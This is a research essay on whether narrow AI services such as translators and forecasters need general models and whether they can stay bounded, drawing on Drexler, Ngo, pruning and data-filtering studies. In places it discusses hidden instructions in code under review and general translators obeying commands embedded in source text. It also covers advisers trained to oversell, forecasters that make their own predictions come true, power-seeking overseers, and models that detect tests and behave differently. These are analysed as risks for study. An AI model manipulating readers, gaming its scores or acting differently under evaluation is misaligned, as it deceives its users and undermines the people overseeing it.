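Text can also mislead a reviewer without giving it orders. Jia Tan described malicious changes as fixes, and a reviewer that understands the word "fix" may look less closely. Human reviewers have this weakness too, since complaints from strangers helped put Jia Tan in charge of releases. Attackers can also weaken narrow tools by persuading the people who configure them. In 2023, Jia Tan got the operators of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service, to test XZ without a feature that the backdoor later relied on.

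Developers could delete all comments and descriptions before the model sees a change. That would remove the easiest places to hide an instruction, though an attacker could still hide one in file or variable names. It would also remove the author's explanation of what the change is for, and comparing that explanation with what the code does is one of the best ways to notice sabotage.

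## Can a strong narrow system be built without a general one?

Most of today's specialised systems for translation and forecasting, such as Algharb and OpenForecaster8B, began as general-purpose models. The finished systems may need general cognition to do their jobs. They may instead need it only during training, in which case developers could remove most of it afterwards. Or they may not need it at either stage, and developers may start from a general model simply because it is cheaper.

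The difference matters for a rule like Aguirre's, which treats narrow systems more leniently. If only the training needs breadth, a superhuman translator could be narrow in both its behaviour and its internals, but somebody would have had to build a general model to produce it.

### Learning a compound skill from simpler ones

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested whether a network can learn a narrow task by training on that task alone. They used an artificial puzzle made up of a row of bits and a few switches. Each switch stands for a simple skill, finding the parity of the bits at certain fixed positions (1 if an odd number of those bits are ones, 0 otherwise). The network has to learn the positions from examples.

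Suppose there are six bits and two switches. Switch A covers positions 1 and 4, and switch B covers positions 2 and 6. If the row is 1 0 1 1 0 1, the answers are as follows:

- With only A on, the relevant bits are 1 and 1, so the answer is 0.
- With only B on, the relevant bits are 0 and 1, so the answer is 1.
- With both on, the relevant bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the answer is 1.

If a network has learned A and B, it can solve the compound puzzle by taking the parity of their two answers. A network trained only on puzzles with both switches on has to find all four positions together. Finding three doesn't improve its accuracy, because the parity of those three bits matches the right answer only half the time.

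The real experiment had 64 bits and four switches, each covering four positions, so the compound skill depended on 16 bits. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four. Michaud and his co-authors trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple skills and the compound one, with compound puzzles making up only a fifth of the examples. Twenty-seven of these networks learned the compound skill within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. Another 40 networks were trained only on the compound skill, and none of them learned it.

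The successful networks probably compute the four simple parities in one layer and combine them in the next. Networks with a single hidden layer can't do this, and they learned the compound skill less often (19 out of 40) and much more slowly. They still did better than networks trained on compound puzzles alone, so the mixture must also help in some other way.

Michaud and colleagues warn that the task is "fairly contrived" and that real tasks may not show such a strong effect. They note that self-driving cars, for instance, don't need to train on a broad collection of text. Their experiment also used only modestly broad training, since the four simple skills were parts of the compound skill. A developer who knew all the parts of a task could presumably train a network on only those parts. Nobody has a complete list of the parts of translation, and training on nearly everything people have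 written is one way to make sure they are included.

There is some evidence of a similar effect in language models. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that models that first learned the component skills needed less than a tenth as many compound examples to start combining them. But learning the parts isn't always enough. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models that had practised only single skills failed badly on the hardest compound tasks, which required them to choose which skill to use next. Single-skill exercises never involve that choice.

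### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

If breadth is needed only during training, developers should be able to train a general model and then extract the part they want. One method is pruning, or deleting parts of the network and usually retraining the rest. Another is distillation, in which a new, smaller network learns to imitate the general model's outputs.

Michaud and colleagues tested whether each skill has its own neurons, which would make pruning easy. They trained parity networks on two separate families of skills, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family. They removed as many as they could without permanently losing the skill they wanted. Even then, a little retraining often brought back part of the unwanted skill too. How entangled the two were varied between networks, depending on the random numbers used to start training.

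Skills become entangled because ordinary training rewards right answers, however the network stores its skills. A network may also need to represent more features than it has neurons, so that each neuron has to contribute to several. The researchers could separate the skills by training further on the wanted one with an added penalty, proportional to the sum over all neurons of

√(w₁² + w₂² + … ),

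where w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights of one neuron. This pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero together, so neurons that the wanted skill doesn't need shrink to almost nothing. After this treatment, retraining could no longer recover the unwanted skill.

They also compared the methods on more natural tasks. For recognising handwritten even digits, pruning a larger network produced smaller accurate networks than distillation or training from scratch. For predicting Python code, they pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general-purpose language model, and retrained it. For a given size and accuracy, this took much less new data than the other two methods. The comparison doesn't count the enormous amount of text already used to train Llama, so it shows the value of starting from a general model but doesn't show the most efficient way to build a Python specialist if no general model existed.

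After enough retraining, deleting parts of the Llama model at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python. The model apparently had no separate set of Python neurons, or none that this method could find. The researchers tested the pruned models only on Python, so the models may have kept many other abilities.

Some larger language models are easier to separate into parts because they are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has 32 experts per layer and uses four at a time. Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, recorded which experts the router used most during translation and deleted the others. With half the experts deleted and no retraining,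 the average translation score fell only from 0.942 to 0.930 out of 1. With three quarters deleted and some retraining on 10,000 of the original model's translations, it was 0.902.

Deleting the most-used experts first hurt translation more than deleting experts at random, so the experts differed in how much they helped. But the scores are automatically computed averages. Translating the sentence about the two nurses with a men's record requires a fact that few texts need, and the rarely used experts could plausibly store such facts. A pruned model could lose many of them with hardly any effect on its average score. Martin and colleagues also tested only translation, so nobody knows whether their specialists can still write a program or answer a chemistry question.

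How well part of a model works without the rest depends partly on how developers trained the model. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) found in *EMO* that an ordinary mixture-of-experts model lost about 10 percentage points on exam questions in a subject when they kept only the quarter of its experts most relevant to that subject. They then trained a model in which all the words of a document had to share one pool of experts. This model lost only about one point in the same test, and with all its experts it did nearly as well as the ordinary model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that confines knowledge of a chosen subject to certain weights during training, so that developers can later remove it by setting those weights to zero.

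These results don't show why the general model can do so many tasks. Michaud and colleagues suggest that it might have learned a large collection of circuits for particular tasks, in which case developers could in principle move the ones they need into a smaller network. If its abilities instead come from a single algorithm, an equally strong narrow system might be very hard to make, because it would need that algorithm too. The success of expert pruning seems to favour separate circuits, but every pruned translator kept all of the original model's attention layers, which could contain a general algorithm.

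### Why a smaller model need not be a narrower one

Companies often shrink a model to make it cheaper to run. WMT, the translation contest where general-purpose models led the 2025 rankings, has a separate competition for shrinking models. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido et al., 2026) reports on the latest round. In the main track, every team had to compress Google's Gemma 3, a general-purpose model with 12 billion weights, and the organisers ran all the compressed models on the same type of computer.

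The most reliable method was to store each weight less precisely. Gemma 3 normally uses 16 bits per weight, which allows 65,536 values, while a 4-bit version allows only 16 values. Deleting large parts of the network worked much worse. The table gives estimated translation quality (higher is better) for the original model and several entries. The last two entries come from a second track, in which teams could start from any model with fewer than 20 billion weights.

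| Model | Size (GiB) | Czech to German | English to Chinese | English to Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, unchanged | 22.7 | 56.3 | 77.0 | 61.5 |
| Gemma 3, 4-bit | 6.0 | 54.9 | 75.7 | 62.1 |
| Gemma 3, half of its feed-forward neurons removed, 4-bit | 4.3 | 26.5 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| The same, with retraining | 4.3 | 44.3 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Gemma 4, 4-bit | 9.6 | 58.7 | 79.1 | 68.2 |
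| Tilde's Czech–German model, 4-bit | 5.3 | 58.0 | – | – |

Rounding a model's weights can shrink it to about a quarter of its size with almost no loss of quality, but this doesn't make it a translation specialist, because rounding affects all of the weights, whether they help with translation or with history questions. A 4-bit Gemma 3 probably keeps most of its other abilities. Some teams did narrow the model a little by deleting the part that processes images and the vocabulary for scripts they didn't need, and neither deletion hurt translation.

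Tilde's entry is closer to a real specialist. The company adapted a model with 15 billion weights to translate between Czech and German, then distilled it into one with 8 billion. The smaller model beat the unchanged Gemma 3, which is more than four times its size. But Tilde started from a different model, so the result doesn't show how much of the advantage came from specialising and how much from a better starting point. Gemma 4, which is just a newer general-purpose model, also beat Gemma 3. Gowda and colleagues therefore write that entries in the second track are not "on equal footing" with the original Gemma 3.

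The scores are somewhat uncertain because a program estimated them without human reference translations. One version of Gemma 3 with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed scored 70.7 for Arabic, far above the unchanged model's 61.5, but a different program scored it slightly below the original. The collapse after heavier pruning is more convincing because it appears in both programs' scores for all three language pairs.

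### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Developers can also try to make a model narrower from the start by removing a subject from its training data. They do this mainly for safety, but it also tests how much a model's abilities depend on each other.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights after filtering out documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, sometimes no better than chance, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. But they did well when given a passage containing the answer. They could still reason with facts they hadn't learned in training, so the two halves of general cognition, breadth and transfer, are at least partly separable.

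Filtering one subject out of a model's training data can slightly weaken the model in related subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical words and phrases from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest models scored near chance on medical entrance and licensing exams. They did slightly worse in biology, but no worse in other sciences or the humanities. The filtering became more effective as models grew. At the largest size, a model trained on the filtered data predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute.

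The same approach works in a model that is already specialised. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. The larger models became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while their performance on other proteins hardly changed. Further training on the removed proteins brought even the largest model back to normal for about $80 of computing. A system can therefore lack knowledge of a subject but need little further training to learn it, so a test like Chollet's, which measures how quickly a system learns something new, would reveal more than an exam on what it already knows.

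All three experiments removed one subject and kept the rest, whereas building a narrow expert means keeping one subject and removing the rest. A model that works without 8% of its training documents might not work without 99%. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Scaling Laws for Code*, which compared models trained only on computer code with models that also received ordinary text. They trained 117 models of up to 3.8 billion weights on code alone and repeated the whole set with each of two mixtures of code and text.

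Adding ordinary text to the training data helped small models that had little code to learn from. It made larger models with plenty of code worse at predicting new code, even though the text didn't replace any of the code. Luo and colleagues suggest that text provides useful general knowledge when code is scarce but distracts the model when there is plenty. This is good evidence that predicting code doesn't require broad training. It is weaker evidence about programming as a service, which involves understanding what a customer wants as well. Public code also includes many comments in ordinary English, so even training on code alone involves some ordinary text.

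### Cost or necessity

Drexler published his report on AI services in early 2019, when developers had just begun to adapt large language models to new tasks. Many readers concluded from it that companies would train a separate model for each task, starting with the cheapest, so that automation would spread gradually through the economy. Instead, developers now mostly train general-purpose models, often called foundation models, once and then adapt them to each task.

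The reason is easy to see with some arithmetic. Suppose that there are N tasks, and that training a model from scratch costs s for each one. A general model costs F to train and a for each task it is adapted to. The general model is cheaper overall whenever

F + N × a < N × s.

As an invented example, say training a separate system for each task costs $1 trillion, while training a general model costs $999 billion, plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. For one task, the two approaches cost the same. For ten tasks, separate training costs $10 trillion and the general model costs $1.009 trillion. Once the general model is trained, each further task is so cheap that automation could come suddenly instead of gradually. Only a few companies could afford the initial training, and everyone else would build on their models.

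This argument explains why general models dominate without assuming that any single task needs one. It depends on general training transferring to new tasks, because otherwise adapting a general model would be no easier than training one from scratch. Tasks must therefore have a good deal in common, but each could still be learnable on its own.

If cost is the whole explanation, we would expect developers to still build narrow systems from scratch when a task is valuable enough and has enough data of its own, as they have for Go, protein structure and weather. If some tasks really need general training, we would expect narrow systems to fall short at those tasks however much developers spend. The parity networks did fall short, at least with up to two billion examples, but translation and forecasting still lack a comparable test.

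A shortage of data falls between the two explanations. Few professional translations exist between Icelandic and most other languages, and only a limited number of elections have been held. More money can't quickly produce much more of either, so developers have to make up the difference with other text. General training may be necessary in practice even if a network with unlimited examples of the task could do without it. The results for code fit this account well, since ordinary text stopped helping once there was enough code.

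Present evidence suggests that general models dominate mostly because of cost and scarce data. Generality has not been shown to be strictly necessary outside artificial puzzles. Running costs favor smaller models, especially for a company that translates billions of sentences, though one that sells advice to chief executives may want as much breadth as possible. But as long as starting from a general model is the cheapest way to make a specialist, many services will be built on the same few models, and a flaw in one of those could appear in thousands of products that seem unrelated.

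## Can a service hold broad knowledge and still stay bounded?

If companies build most services on a few general-purpose models, many products with one narrow job will contain general cognition. That doesn't necessarily make them dangerous, since a translation service that understood chemistry, politics and human motives might still only translate. Drexler made this argument in 2019, just before large language models showed how much one system could know.

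### The argument from translation

One way to keep an AI system safe is to limit what it knows, because a system with no information about people can't make plans that involve them. Drexler thinks this could work for some tasks but not for translation, which calls for "integrated knowledge of indefinite scope". His reasons for thinking that such a translator could be safe anyway are roughly these:

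1. Developers train the system on translations and score it only on translations.
2. Training therefore favours any knowledge that improves the translation, however broad, but gives no credit for effects on the rest of the world.
3. The finished system is a function that takes one string of text and returns another.
4. More knowledge makes the returned text better, but it doesn't give the system anything else to do.

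Drexler's evidence came from Google's translation networks of the time. One had 278 million weights and handled 12 language pairs nearly as well as the best networks for single pairs. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar activations whatever their language, so the network seemed to represent meaning as well as wording. Another had 137 billion weights divided among specialised sub-networks. Drexler suggested that similar networks could learn history, molecular biology and mathematics. He expected developers to let the parts share knowledge freely, because a translator of chemistry textbooks benefits from mathematics. He pointed out that the training data, the score and the limits on computing had implicitly defined the task, so nobody had needed a formal definition of translation to keep these systems on task.

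Drexler expects broad knowledge to be harmless in driving cars or planning a city's transport, but calls the full range of such tasks "an open question". He contrasts these with an autonomous corporation that maximises profit without constraint, where similar understanding could create "enormous risks". A translator's task ends when the text is translated, but a corporation can always seek more profit, including by deceiving customers or bribing officials. The knowledge of what people want that helps a translator choose words would also help the corporation decide whom to bribe.

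The weakest part of the argument is its description of the translator as a function from text to text, which also fits a chatbot that writes computer viruses. Training keeps the translator on task, but most of the best translators are now general-purpose models that receive translation as an instruction. Such models sometimes obey instructions in the text they are translating, as most did with the note asking for Japanese. Drexler's argument therefore applies better to a network trained only to translate than to a general model told to translate.

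### Limits on information and resources

Drexler's report also describes restrictions that work even if nobody understands what happens inside the network. Developers can penalize a system for its size and computing time, so that training removes abilities the task doesn't use. He writes that "an efficient text-translation system will never plan a vehicle path".

This pressure removes irrelevant abilities, which are not the same as general ones. Suppose that some piece of machinery improves the score by g on a share f of inputs, and that keeping it costs c per input. It is worth keeping when

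f × g > c.

In translation, f is zero for machinery that can only steer a car, but small and positive for machinery that works out who is related to whom or follows a mathematical proof. If errors on texts that need this machinery are penalised heavily enough, even strict optimisation will keep it. Developers who start from a general-purpose model may also leave irrelevant abilities in place, since they can shrink the model without removing them.

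Other limits apply to a service's inputs, memory and calls to other services. Drexler notes that a system can't use information missing from both its training and its inputs unless it can infer it, and nobody could infer an encyclopaedia article from physics alone. A chain of services has the same limit, because no service can pass on information it doesn't have. Engineers can also reset a service after every task, so that it remembers nothing about earlier customers, and monitor which other services it calls. A system that organises food production would normally call services for cooking and delivery, so a request for help making a nerve poison would be a warning sign.

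A translation system is trained on texts about almost every subject, so limits on information restrict it very little. Limits on memory, computing time and access to other systems still work, because translating doesn't require it to remember past customers or send e-mails.

### An empty learner

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, had proposed a stricter control on knowledge. It assumes that AI systems can already improve other AI systems, and tries to separate the ability to learn from what a system has learned:

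1. Developers have a capable AI system rewrite itself to be as small as possible, provided that the result can still learn a wide range of subjects. (MDL stands for minimum description length.)
2. This strips out facts, which take up space and are easy to teach again. It should also strip out any detailed plans for acting in the world, because such plans depend on facts.
3. Developers teach each copy of the nearly empty learner one subject and keep track of everything they put in.
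4. After each task they restore the copy to a saved state, so that it retains nothing from the task.

The result might be a superhuman designer of hypersonic aircraft with no exposure to politics or any human language. It would have the transferable reasoning of general cognition but little of its breadth. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models are modest evidence that such reasoning and breadth can be separated.

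A very capable system might infer things nobody taught it. Drexler warned that, for everyday knowledge of the world, how much it could infer "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". Translation systems learn from that kind of knowledge, so the 2015 method would be hard to apply to them. It is much better suited to aircraft design or theorem proving.

### Moving knowledge out of the weights

Drexler reviewed his 2019 report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He had pictured specialised systems that each provided their own service, but now saw one general technology providing many. He thought this supported the argument from translation, because developers could focus a model with broad knowledge on one task through further training or a prompt. He described the resulting focus as flawed but bounded. He was less comfortable with the models' ability to imitate people of every kind, including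 people who seek power, and thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected.

His later essays propose keeping much of a system's knowledge outside the model. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, written around the end of 2025, predicts that knowledge will move out of "opaque parameter blobs" and into stores that people can inspect and update. *Large Knowledge Models*, from earlier that year, describes how this might work. An AI system would convert documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, much like a language model's activations. Each entry would record its sources, and developers could correct or delete it without retraining anything. A language model would look up entries as it needed them.

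A translator built this way could have languages and reasoning in its weights and look up the rules of athletics. Its operators could delete whole subjects from the store or block access to them, and could log what the translator consulted. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, also from 2025, Drexler extends the idea to models that direct other models. Developers could filter such a model's training data and give it selective access to outside knowledge, so knowing what to ask would matter more than knowing the answers.

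But knowing what to ask can take broad knowledge. The translators that translated the record-holding nurses as women almost certainly had the rule about men's records in their weights but didn't identify it as relevant. An external store wouldn't fix this, because a translator that flags nothing odd in the sentence won't query the store.

Moving knowledge into an external store also leaves the model's ability to reason in its weights. Keeping less chemistry in the weights would partly address a regulator's worry about misuse of stolen weights, but a thief could connect them to another store.

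### Can bounded services do everything?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo accepted that many services would stay bounded but questioned whether they would be enough. He thought it would be hard to make each powerful service safe, and hard to combine weak ones into something that could compete with a single general agent.

Ngo gave his own essay as an example of a task that seemed hard to divide. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that came from many conversations, drew on a lot of background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold that impression while another did the writing. He allowed that the best system might have parts, but doubted that they would correspond to jobs people could name. If any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of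 the human brain would be one, but nobody would call the whole person bounded.

He also expected different services to need much the same abilities, so that merging them would be more efficient. He was largely right, because developers now adapt one foundation model to many tasks, as Matthew Barnett observed in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*. Drexler replies that a shared model can still perform separate, bounded jobs, and he thinks cost will eventually favour specialised models. Doubling a model's size and training it on twice as much text takes about four times the computation. The computing budget for one model with 500 billion weights could therefore train a hundred with 50 billion each, though someone would still have to gather the specialised data and coordinate the models.

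Ngo saw the most danger in coordination. To combine services for an unfamiliar task, an overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to manage complicated plans for a long time. If it had goals of its own, it could use every other service to pursue them. In an online exchange about the essay, one reader replied that a service can have broad understanding, as translation shows, and that an overseer could itself consist of bounded services. For example, one service might propose plans and others criticise them, with a person making the choice. The reader and Ngo agreed that their dispute was ultimately about how well such tasks can be divided.

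They disagreed more sharply about human control. The reader imagined a chief executive using an AI adviser much as drivers use Google Maps, nearly always following its directions but checking that the road isn't closed. Ngo thought the AI would then in effect be running the company, with a person ready to stop it, much as a board of directors oversees a chief executive.

The map example supports the reader only when a person can recognise a mistake. A driver can see a barrier across the road, but a chief executive may be unable to see that a five-year strategy will fail. Drexler's proposal to have other AI systems criticise the plan would help if those systems didn't share the adviser's blind spots, but the models on GitHub's code-review panel seem to share each other's. Drexler acknowledges in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that a coordinating model with few abilities of its own could direct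 enormous resources, so making the overseer less capable wouldn't necessarily make it safe.

### A thin wrapper around a general reasoner

A commenter in an online discussion of Drexler's report raised another challenge. A defender of the report had suggested services that would warn people about the risks of new inventions, for example by predicting how disruptive a technology would be. The commenter asked how anyone would build such a service. New technologies are rare and unlike each other, so a narrow system would have few past cases to learn from and could easily miss what was new about the latest one. The service might instead be a thin wrapper around a general-purpose reasoner, but people who had such a reasoner would already have used it to invent risky technologies and to replace many of the narrow services.

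The defender admitted having no detailed answer, but pointed to the general trend of AI systems handling increasingly complicated tasks. A system might answer a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones that existing services could handle. The commenter found this reasonable but thought it made the timing problem worse. If protective services depend on many other services, those others arrive first, and somebody can use them to do harm.

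The objection is strong as a claim about cognition. Predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is close to a textbook case of a task that needs breadth and transfer, and current forecasting services are software wrapped around general-purpose models. But such a service can still be bounded. If it receives a description of an invention, returns a report and keeps neither, it is as restricted as a translation service built on the same model. The wrapper can't restrict anyone who has the model without it, so the objection is mostly about who has access to general models.

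### Influence through a narrow output

Even a service that only returns text or a number affects the world through the people who read it. Drexler discusses this problem for systems that give advice and argues that much depends on how developers score them.

Suppose an adviser can either honestly describe a plan worth £10 million, which half of clients would follow, or oversell a plan worth £7 million, which 90% would follow. A client who doesn't follow the advice gains nothing. If developers score the adviser by its average results, the honest description scores £5 million and the sales pitch £6.3 million, so training favours the worse plan. Drexler proposes scoring advice by its result if the client follows it. The scores are then £10 million and £7 million, and persuading more clients no longer raises them.

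The remedy needs some care, because developers see results only from clients who followed the advice. If a plan would earn £10 million for half of the clients and £2 million for the rest, the average is £6 million when everyone follows it. Wording that puts off the clients who would earn £2 million raises the average among followers to £10 million without improving the plan. To avoid rewarding such wording, developers would have to estimate what the plan would have earned for every client, including those who ignored it.

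Forecasts can have a similar effect. When an event's true chance q is fixed, a forecaster can't reduce the q(1 − q) part of the expected Brier score. But a published forecast can change q. Say a trusted service gives a bank a 20% chance of failing, the bank's customers stay calm, and the chance really is 20%. The expected score is 0.16. If the service had said 95%, customers might have rushed to withdraw their money and made that figure correct, for an expected score of 0.0475. Lower scores are better, so the service would do better with the forecast that ruins the bank, although both forecasts are accurate.

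A system can learn this behaviour without wanting a bank to fail, if it is trained on events that its own published forecasts influenced. Developers can prevent this by training it on past events, as Chandak and colleagues did with old news articles, and then keeping its weights fixed while the service is in use.

Translations are longer than forecasts and leave more room for influence. A forecast in whole percentages has 101 possible values, or less than seven bits. If each of a novel's 5,000 sentences has just two equally good wordings, the translator's choices can carry 5,000 bits, which is enough to tilt the reader's sympathy towards one character throughout. Drexler's restrictions reduce the opportunity for this, because a translator that keeps no memory between jobs can't learn how its readers reacted, but they don't remove a tilt already present from training.

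Such a tilt could come from ordinary commercial pressure. Drexler warns that the most popular advisers may be those that seduce clients instead of helping them. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025), he treats this as a greater worry than machines that fight for survival, comparing AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing. Social media algorithms, for example, held people's attention, as their developers had selected them to do, and caused addiction and polarisation. A translator scored by customer satisfaction might learn to soften insults that the reader needed to see.

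### From general cognition to broad goals

The well-known arguments that advanced AI would seek power depend on the system's goals as well as its general cognition. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe the claim that, "under certain assumptions", such systems are likely to seek power dangerously in pursuit of their goals. Money, computers and staying switched on are useful for almost any large goal, but they are of little use to a system that only has to translate a paragraph and has no goals about what happens afterwards.

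Drexler argues that training doesn't give AI systems such a stake by default. Evolution kept only organisms that survived and reproduced, so all their abilities developed to serve those ends. Training keeps weights that do well on the task, and whether a particular copy survives makes no difference to its score. He accepts that goals can still arise in other ways, such as from imitating human writing, from some kinds of trial-and-error training, or from businesses that want systems to pursue profit. He calls these risks contingent, meaning they depend on choices developers can change.

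Some of his claims about bounded tasks depend on those choices too. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* holds that optimising a bounded task means using fewer resources. That is true if developers penalise the system for using resources, as the 2019 report recommends. If the reward depends only on finishing the task, it doesn't favour using less computing.

The opposing view is that certain abilities come with goals. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* links skill at long tasks to behaviour that looks like wanting something. A system that manages a construction project for two years has to keep steering towards the finished building as suppliers fail and plans change, which looks much like wanting the building. One reader objected that people can plan to destroy the world without wanting to. Another replied that a planner needn't want what its plan would achieve,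 but that this doesn't show it could plan without wanting anything at all.

On this view, the danger grows with the length of the task and the obstacles in the way, not with breadth of knowledge. A translator needs very broad knowledge but faces no outside obstacles while it works. Ngo's overseer needs both broad knowledge and the persistence to get past obstacles. The two positions are therefore closer on translation than they first appear, and they disagree most about whether anyone can divide long projects into jobs as self-contained as translating a page.

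Translation also shows how hard it would be to find goals by looking inside a network. To translate a thriller, a system has to follow the villain's plan to seize power, including whom the villain intends to deceive and why. A researcher who found a detailed representation of that plan in the activations would have learned only that the system understood the book. To show that the system itself had the goal of seizing power, the researcher would need evidence that the representation changed the system's choices in unrelated work.

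### Testing whether a service stays bounded

Accuracy scores measure how well a service does its job, but rarely whether it does anything else. To test a translator, researchers could give it versions of the same contract or news report that differ only in who benefits from favourable wording, such as the translator's developer or a competitor. Bilingual judges who didn't know which version was which could then check the translations for a consistent slant. To test a forecaster, researchers could publish a random half of its forecasts and keep the rest sealed. If the published forecasts came true more often than equally confident sealed ones, the service would be influencing events.

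Such tests need a lot of cases. If judges find no slanted translations among 3,000, they can be 95% confident that the true rate on similar texts is below about 0.1%. For a service that translates a million texts a day, that still allows up to about a thousand slanted translations daily. The result also covers only texts like those in the sample, so a sample without peace treaties would miss a slant that appears only in them. A general-purpose model might also detect the test and behave differently during it. This is less of a concern for a network trained only on translations.

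To test whether Drexler's approach can compete with a single agent, researchers could give the same long project to one general agent and to a set of bounded services with human decisions in between, then compare cost, quality and unwanted side effects. This would directly address Ngo's main doubt, but it would be slow. A translator can produce 3,000 test translations in an afternoon, while 3,000 trials of an overseer on year-long projects would take 3,000 years if run one after another, or a year with 3,000 copies running at once, each directing real services.
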